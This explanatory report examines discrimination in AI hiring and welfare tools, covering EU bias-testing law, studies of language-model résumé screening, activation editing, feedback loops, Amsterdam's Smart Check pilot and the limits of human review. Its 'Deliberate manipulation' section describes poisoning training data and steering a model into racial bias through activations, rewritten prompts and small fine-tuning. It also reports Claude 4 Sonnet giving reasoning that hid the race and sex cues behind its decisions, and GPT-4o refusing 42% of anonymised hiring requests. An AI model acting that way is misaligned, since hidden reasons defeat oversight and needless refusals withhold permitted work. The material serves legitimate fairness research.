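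The choice also matters in court. Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer that has justified a practice that has a disparate impact can still lose if the complainant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it. In the EU, an employer will struggle to show that its means were necessary if a less harmful model was available and worked about as well.

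This approach avoids separate cut-offs because the chosen model applies one rule to everybody. The developer still chooses the model with group results in mind, which worries American employers because of *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done much better than Black ones, and the US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment. Those candidates had already taken the exam, whereas a developer that compares draft models before anyone applies takes no result away from anyone, so its position looks considerably safer.

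If a developer compares 200 versions of a model and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, that gap is probably small partly by chance, so the developer should measure it again on data not used in the search. Accuracy usually means agreement with past labels. If those labels undervalue women, a model that appears slightly less accurate may assess applicants better.

### Why testing needs sensitive data

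Checking whether a system disadvantages a group requires knowing who belongs to it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example adapted from a Dutch audit. An agency pays a lower grant to students who live with their parents, and uses a system to find students who falsely claim to have moved out. The system uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnicity. To check whether these factors act as proxies for ethnicity, the agency would have to measure how each relates to it, and then try to predict ethnicity from all three together, because several weak predictors can together be a strong one. In the real case, the auditors had no sensitive data and tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Such tests can give a first impression but cannot show how a particular ethnic group fared.

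EU data protection law, the GDPR, makes such tests difficult. It generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include four of the six characteristics in the EU equality directives: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. For the other four, it could ask for explicit consent, but consent is often invalid because, for example, a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

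Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026 to replace the narrower Article 10(5), creates an exception. Providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data to the extent "strictly necessary" for the bias checks and corrections that Article 10 requires. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
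- There are technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the use was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

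The exception already applies, although providers of hiring tools have no duty to look for bias until December 2027. The legislators wanted companies to be able to prepare.

Article 4a(2) extends the same permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. The bias they are looking for must risk the same kinds of harm as under Article 10. This helps companies such as Breeze, a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said that Breeze could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But as van Bekkum pointed out, the original exception would not have covered the data Breeze needed, because dating apps are not high-risk.

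The extension may matter most to employers. Van Bekkum read the original exception as covering only bias in the datasets used for development, not bias that arises when someone uses a system in a new setting. The same reading could apply to the provider's exception, which is still tied to Article 10, but the deployer's exception is not tied to that article. An employer could therefore test whether a tool it bought treats its own applicants differently by ethnicity. The fourth condition seems to stop the employer from sending the data to the software company that could fix the problem, though it could presumably still report the results.

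In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias may harm many more people than the testing does. But they objected that the Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and feared that companies would abuse a loose exception to collect sensitive data. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also asked for examples, and for clarity about whether companies would have a duty to test.

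The legislators accepted much of this. The final text restores strict necessity, states that Article 4a(2) creates no duty, and gives the example of systems that assess applications for public permits or licences. It still does not define how serious a likely bias must be. According to *A view from Brussels*, a column published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the Commission and the Board have been preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection.

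### Removing names from what a language model reads

Many employers now screen résumés with large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. An employer that uses one did not choose its training data, labels or features, so it cannot use many of the usual methods for preventing discrimination. The remaining options are to change the model's input, its instructions or the model itself.

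The simplest step is to remove names and other personal details. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well this hides ethnicity and sex. They generated 100 nameless résumés for real jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes, producing 4,000 versions with the same qualifications. The 18 language models they tested could identify ethnicity and sex from these details with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

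The models also treated the groups differently. In one test, a model compared each version with the original résumé; in another, it scored each version separately. In both, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged about 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men generally ranked highest, and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Some of these details might be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club can suggest technical interest. But when the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, even though none of the jobs explicitly required a language.

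Languages alone were enough for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to identify ethnicity almost perfectly. But Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their test does not show that deleting only the languages would work, and other cues such as "mosque volunteering" would remain. The résumés were also synthetic and deliberately stereotyped, so the gaps measure how models react to strong cues and may be smaller for real applicants.

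Audits of this kind can also produce false alarms. *Beyond the Name* (2026) ran 41,717 comparisons and found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 under a standard design that forces a model to choose between two résumés. It traced that ratio to the forced choice and the order of the résumés rather than real bias. Tan and colleagues' result is more credible because they allowed ties and ran each comparison in both orders.

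### Instructions and further training

An employer can also instruct a model not to discriminate. This worked well in early tests, in which the résumés differed only in the applicant's name or pronouns. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with four different anti-bias instructions and found almost no difference between groups. They then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B went from a 2% gap in interview rates to an 11% gap in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

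This result is roughly the opposite of the one in Singapore, where men did better in most comparisons and two minority groups did worst. The studies used different models, groups and cues, so they do not contradict each other. But a company cannot assume it knows whom its model will favour, or correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment. Favouring women over equally qualified men is also unlawful.

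Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably reduce discrimination. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap, though some models improved and others got worse.

Further training changes the model itself. A developer can, for instance, train it to give the same score to paired résumés that differ only in cues to sex or ethnicity. This takes more data and computing power than giving the model an instruction, and the model may learn to ignore the cues in its training pairs but still react to others. Karvonen and Marks think targeted training might eventually remove some of the bias they found, but they tested a different remedy.

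### Editing a model's internal representations

Their remedy changes the model's calculations as it reads. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts, including sex and race, correspond roughly to directions in the space that these numbers describe. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
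2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move each activation, *v*, to the midpoint.

In symbols, the last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along *u*, and *v′* is the edited activation. Résumés that the model would have represented as male or female now have the same value along that line, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. Unlike a separate cut-off, the edit applies the same operation to every applicant.

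Karvonen and Marks tried this on four open models, whose internal workings anyone can modify. Gaps typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, even in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. The edit also worked when race was only implied. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants in alumni groups of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those in alumni groups of Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, although the researchers had found the direction for race in separate texts that stated race or signalled it through names.

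The edit lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point, but lowered Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7 points. The bias tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and they cannot establish whether the improvement would last in use. An employer that uses a commercial model only over the internet has no access to its activations, so the model's developer would have to make the edit.

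## Does a system that tested fair stay fair in use?

A fairness test measures how a system treats a particular set of people at one time, but the employer then uses the system on other people, often for years. Robustness against discrimination means that group differences stay small after release.

Engineers distinguish natural robustness, which is resistance to unintended changes such as noisier data or a new kind of applicant, from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberate manipulation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match natural robustness to Article 15(4) of the AI Act and adversarial robustness to Article 15(5).

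Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a system's accuracy on the original test data with its accuracy on changed data, but this can miss discrimination. Suppose a tool misjudges 10% of both men and women in testing, but 5% of men and 15% of women a year later. If equal numbers of men and women apply, its overall error rate is still 10%. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but as Nolte and colleagues point out, the act does not define the word. A provider therefore cannot tell how far the gap between groups may widen before the system breaks the rule.

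### A different population

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the cases the system handles in use. It can create a gap between groups even if the system doesn't change.

Suppose a system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants with one employer and 25% of those with several, because the system treats irregular income as a sign of fraud. The agency tests it in one city and then uses it in another, where far more people in group B have several jobs.

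| City | Group | Honest claimants with several employers | Honest claimants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test city | A | 20% | 9% |
| Test city | B | 20% | 9% |
| New city | A | 20% | 9% |
| New city | B | 60% | 17% |

The test result was correct for the test city. The agency could have foreseen the problem if it had also compared error rates by type of work.

A new gap does not prove that the model is badly made. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally well for all of them, because the groups' data differ. Forcing equal performance would make predictions worse for some group. The agency would still have to justify group B's disadvantage in law.

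Medical imaging offers a fairly direct test because researchers can run the same model on another hospital's scans. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. In the 27 that used data from a new centre, accuracy fell by a median of about 6 percentage points. Only 11 studies compared groups of patients, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. With so few comparisons, a hospital will rarely know which patients a drop in accuracy affects, and the drop alone does not establish discrimination.

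Fairness methods can also stop working when the data change. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports on fair representation learning, which tries to remove information about group membership from what a model learns. Under distribution shift, this helped the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart in the images, but made results substantially worse for both groups when they were hard to tell apart. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of a method for analysing hidden subgroups in retinal images. The simpler version did slightly better on images from the original source but worse on images from handheld cameras, so a developer choosing between them on the original data would have picked the worse one for handheld use.

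### Feedback loops

A system can also change its own data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that decides where police patrol. The simplest version has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, which represent recorded crimes. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it names. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball for that neighbourhood. Crime in the other neighbourhood goes unrecorded.

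Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. The table shows one possible run.

| Crimes found so far | A balls | B balls | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One, in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two, both in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Three, all in A | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Runs like this are common. The first three crimes all come from the same neighbourhood half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer chose by coin toss each morning. Where the split eventually settles depends on the starting records and early luck. If each neighbourhood starts with one ball, the split is equally likely to settle at any level.

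The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B. In the model, all patrols eventually go to B. Even when 90% of the balls are B's, 91% of the new ones are too, so B's share keeps rising. If B's residents mostly belong to an ethnic minority, a difference of one percentage point in crime leads police to treat them very differently.

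Residents' reports weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols, but they did not eliminate it in simulations that Ensign and colleagues ran with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Discarding some of the crimes that police discovered themselves worked. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With a 10% crime rate in both places, 1,000 patrols find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and 9 of each remain. This correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it would not help if they searched people more aggressively in A.

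Hiring tools have a similar problem, because they learn about job performance only from the people an employer hires. Suppose 60% of applicants would do well in a job, whether or not they have a career gap, and a tool rejects any type of applicant whose chance of success it estimates at below 50%. It has data on 500 people without a gap and estimates their success rate correctly. It has data on only five people with a gap, of whom two did well. Two or fewer out of five would do well by chance about three times in ten, but the tool estimates a 40% success rate and rejects all applicants with a gap. The employer then hires nobody whose performance could correct the estimate.

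If all five had done well, the error would have corrected itself, because the tool would have advanced more applicants with career gaps and their results would have brought the estimate down towards 60%. Mistakes that exclude a group therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that favour it, and small groups are more at risk because the first estimates rest on few people. The employer can break the loop by interviewing some applicants at random, whatever their scores, though some of those interviews will be wasted.

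The AI Act's specific rule on feedback loops does not cover fixed models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of these models may still have to address feedback loops, because a system's outputs can change the population it is used on and so reduce the accuracy that Article 15(1) requires.

### Small changes around a language model

How a language model treats applicants can depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions failed once a prompt included realistic details about an employer, and their tests of commercial models show that the failures are hard to predict. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of Meta's company culture and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to interview each candidate. The models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates.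 The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. In that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone.

Meta's text contained phrases about diversity, which might have explained the preference, but the gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed them. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned these traits. Editing the open models' activations remained the more reliable remedy.

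Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, also found instructions unreliable. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore names and sex made no meaningful difference. Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap. But names were the only sign of sex the researchers varied, and Tan and colleagues found that other details can reveal it.

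*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared instructed models' answers with those the same models gave when they had no information about race or sex. The instructions mostly reduced gaps between groups but moved the answers further from those the models gave without that information, so a smaller gap may hide new distortions.

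The wording of a job advert can also introduce bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models with profiles that stated each candidate's sex or race. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and matching job titles, lowered women's scores. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer therefore needs to test its model with its own adverts.

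A company should also test every output it intends to use. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the men a higher average salary in both recruiter roles, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women. A company that checked only interview decisions could find no disadvantage for women and still use the same tool to offer them less money.

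Each new version of a model needs a new test. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in names typical of Black or white Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap by race or sex. The newest result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plain prompt without the kind of company description that led to bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. It also covers only race and sex. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

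### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers can create a difference between groups on purpose, for example through data poisoning. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the records of 10,000 past employees, including 500 from an ethnic minority, of whom 250 did well. An attacker adds records of 125 invented minority employees who all did badly. The minority's recorded success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The false records make up just over 1% of the data, so the tool's overall accuracy may hardly change.

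Language models can also be vulnerable through their prompts or further training. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested the open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white applicants. Its decisions showed no racial bias, but its internal activations for the two groups grew further apart from layer to layer. The researchers then amplified that difference and added it to the activations in the middle layers, which reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction had much less effect.

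The researchers also had a second language model rewrite the prompt until Gemma treated applicants with Black-associated names significantly worse, though the prompt didn't openly ask it to discriminate. Further training that adjusted fewer than 6,000 parameters, in a model with about 12 billion, also produced a consistent bias. The researchers had full access to the model, and few outsiders would have as much access to a bank's system. But the experiments give a bank good reason to repeat its fairness tests after it changes the prompt or retrains the model, even for an innocent purpose.

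Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". An employer that writes a biased prompt for its own tool is not a third party, and the remedy against the employer is equality law.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, shows how a fairness result can fail to hold in use despite careful preparation. The city built the model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real problems, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

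The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and excluded sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the flags without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also measured its caseworkers and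 found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The choice of metric mattered here. In one set of figures for the original model, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants fared worse by that measure.

The developers reweighted the training records by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in tests. They did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality could not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop.

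In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the underlying figures and the platform gives none. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about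 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 times in 100. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low, because investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A low cut-off would explain the excess flags but not which groups received them. The applicants may also have changed since the first test, and investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong were partly subjective.

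The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

One view is that the testing worked as it should, because the city measured what happened to real applicants, found a problem and stopped before the model could affect many more people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the Amsterdam project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Opponents of the pilot accept that the old process discriminated,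 but they never thought the city should experiment on welfare applicants.

Most of the credit goes to the live measurement, because the tests before the pilot had cleared the model. The city's public entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, still lists more equal treatment on "almost all sensitive characteristics" as an advantage of the model, based on an analysis from before the pilot.

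### Defences and what they miss

A subgroup stress test varies the conditions that might change in use and measures the results for each group. For example, the benefits agency could test its system on a population with more irregular incomes. Tan and colleagues advise employers to vary the demographic cues in résumés and to audit each model in the setting where they will use it. Testers can easily overlook a group, as Amsterdam did when it left parents out of its bias analysis. Automated searches may help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes one that looks for factors that affect a language model's decisions but do not appear in its reasoning.

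Error rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If a tool wrongly rejects 10 of 50 qualified applicants from a minority, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. *KAISEN* (2026), which audited medical risk models on synthetic data, therefore recommends reporting how many people each result is based on.

A drift alarm compares recent data with the test data and alerts someone if they differ. An alarm based on overall accuracy would miss an increase in errors for women if errors for men fell enough to cancel it out. Separate alarms for each group require data on who belongs to each one, and an alarm based on errors requires data on how people performed, which employers rarely have for applicants they rejected. More alarms also mean more false ones. If an employer checks ten groups every week, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm,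 about 40% of weeks will have at least one.

A fallback mode stops the system or passes cases to another process. Recital 75 of the AI Act mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. A hiring tool might send unfamiliar foreign diplomas to a recruiter, though immigrants may then wait longer for an answer. A fallback does nothing about cases the system classifies as normal, and the replacement process may be biased too, as Amsterdam's was. Some interruptions are unplanned. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter to replace names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

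Retraining rules set out in advance when developers will update a model, which data they will use and which tests the new version must pass. The rules can require developers to include some randomly selected cases in the new data, to limit feedback loops, and to repeat all the group comparisons. New data will not help if they contain the same bias as the old data. An employer that uses a supplier's model over the internet may have little control over updates, and if the supplier replaces the model, the employer's test results will be for a system it no longer uses.

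## Can a reviewer see discrimination in individual outputs?

Technical tests and drift alarms miss some biased outputs, which a case reviewer then has to catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Even under good conditions, a careful and unprejudiced reviewer can miss indirect discrimination, because it is a pattern across cases and the reviewer sees one case at a time.

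### A pattern that no single file contains

When a hiring tool marks down career gaps and so shortlists fewer women than men, the disadvantage appears only in the totals. A recruiter who opens a rejected woman's file will rarely know how the tool scored a similar man. Even a perfect comparison would not reveal it, because a man with the same gap gets the same score.

American law has a separate kind of claim for such patterns. Open Casebook's *Pattern-or-Practice Discrimination* gives *Teamsters v United States* (1977) as an example of a case about an employer's whole hiring practice rather than one decision.

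People notice discrimination more easily when they see the data together. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes studies in which students received data on sex, performance and pay in a hypothetical company where all ten departments discriminated. Half saw the data in one large table, and half saw one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination.

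The size of the injustice matters too. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* reports a similar experiment in which participants easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but found discrimination harder to detect when it did not reverse the order of pay. A hiring tool that takes a few points off every woman's score will seldom rank a woman below an obviously weaker man, so most of its errors will be harder to notice.

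A reviewer who looks at many outputs together can still misjudge them by looking only at the people selected or only at those rejected. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a tool shortlists half of each, the shortlist and the rejections each contain 100 men and 50 women. A reviewer may see bias against women in the shortlist, or bias against men in the rejections. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination*, found that people expect equal numbers in whichever group they see and overlook information they could infer but are not shown.

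### How many cases reveal a gap

A reviewer could keep a tally of outcomes by sex. To work out how long this would take, let *p₁* be the share of men the tool shortlists, *p₂* the share of women, and *n* the number of each that the reviewer sees. The gap in the tally will vary by chance around the true gap. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

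By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. The reviewer also wants a good chance of finding a gap that does exist. For an 80% chance, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

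n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For selection rates of 50% and 40%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people per group. Rates of 10% and 8% have the same ratio, 0.8, but differ by only 2 percentage points, so *n* rises to about 3,200.

The table converts these numbers into working time for a recruiter who spends ten minutes on each file for six hours a day, or 180 files a week. The middle row uses a version of the formula for groups of unequal size.

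| Selection rates | People needed | Files in total | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40%, equal groups | 385 in each group | 770 | 4 |
| 50% for a majority, 40% for a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants | 1,890 and 210 | 2,100 | 12 |
| 10% and 8%, equal groups | 3,200 in each group | 6,400 | 36 |

Many employers never receive 6,400 applications for one kind of job, and the tool may change several times in 36 weeks. A recruiter's everyday impressions are a poor substitute for the tally. If the true shortlisting rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, a recruiter who sees 18 men and 18 women a day will find at least as many women as men on the shortlist about one day in three.

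Reviewers can read faster. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. At that pace, a recruiter would get through 770 files in just over three hours. But the participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

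Sharing the work makes the pattern harder to see. If ten recruiters divide 1,000 applications equally, each sees about 50 men and 50 women. With rates of 50% and 40%, a recruiter who keeps a perfect tally has roughly a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Someone who combined the ten tallies would have about an 89% chance.

The 5% level is a convention, and a recruiter can raise a concern on weaker evidence but will then raise more false alarms. A recruiter may also notice that the tool marks down career gaps long before noticing the effect on women. By the formula, about 20 applicants with a gap and 20 without are enough to detect a difference between shortlisting rates of 20% and 60%. A quarter of the applicants in the example have a gap, so the recruiter would need about 80 files, or just over two days of work. Detecting the resulting difference between men and women,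 56% against 44%, would take about 540 files. A recruiter who knows that women more often take career breaks can therefore report a likely problem early. However, the recruiter has to think of checking career gaps, and somebody who checks 20 irrelevant details at the 5% level will find one false pattern on average.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Instead of counting, a reviewer can judge whether each output is fair. Signal detection theory is a way of measuring how well people do this kind of task. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect physical signals such as tones. Applied to oversight, it separates two things:

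- Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the reviewer tells unfair outputs from fair ones.
- The criterion, written *c*, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting.

Both come from the hit rate *H*, the share of unfair outputs to which the reviewer objects, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of fair outputs to which the reviewer objects:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

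*Z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who objects at random has a *d′* of 0. A reviewer with a positive *c* tends to let outputs pass.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study human oversight. They argue that oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, including unfairness. They also point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The output for the woman with the career gap was fair by one standard, because the tool would treat a man with the same history identically, but unfair by another, because a career gap is a poor guide to whether she can do the job. Two equally attentive reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the output was an error.

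Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured sensitivity and criterion in a task much like case review, although the decisions came from a fictional panel of supervisors rather than an AI system. The 247 participants first inferred from examples the rule for when an employee deserved a pay rise, which was an average above 3.5 on three performance scores. They could continue only after predicting 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. They then saw 256 close decisions, each with the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged those they suspected of bias. The panel had refused a rise to half of the deserving women and granted one to half of the undeserving men.

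Participants' average sensitivity of 1.66 and average criterion of 0.15 correspond to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and objecting to about 16% of the just ones. A quarter of the decisions were unjust, so at these rates about 60% of objections would be correct. Participants did respectably, but it helped that they had practised a clear rule, had the scores they needed to apply it, and knew that employees had complained of bias.

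Unfair outputs may be much rarer in practice. The table assumes that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unfair. The first row uses the averages from the experiment, and the others show what happens if the reviewer's criterion or sensitivity changes.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits (of 20 unfair) | False alarms (of 980 fair) | Objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 1.66 | 0.15 | 15 | 160 | 9% |
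| Quicker to object | 1.66 | −0.50 | 18 | 363 | 5% |
| Slower to object | 1.66 | 1.00 | 9 | 33 | 21% |
| Better at telling them apart | 2.50 | 0.15 | 17 | 79 | 18% |

In the first row, more than nine in ten of the reviewer's objections are wrong, even though the reviewer is neither careless nor prejudiced. A recruiter who learns this may well become slower to object, and would then miss more than half of the unfair outputs. Changing the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas greater sensitivity reduces both. However, Jakob and colleagues found that their experimental changes shifted the criterion much more readily than sensitivity.

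An AI recommendation can also change a reviewer's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before making a positive judgment. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who saw recommendations from an AI system with 70% accuracy needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked alone, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether it was present, did not differ significantly. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Judging sets of words is very different from hiring, but the result is a reason to doubt that expertise alone keeps a reviewer's standard of evidence steady.

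### Catching errors but missing the pattern

Participants in these experiments could find the unjust decisions from the scores alone, without considering anyone's sex, so high sensitivity does not mean that they recognised discrimination. In their third study, Jakob and colleagues had the panel make as many mistakes about men as about women, and sensitivity was nearly the same as before, at 1.74.

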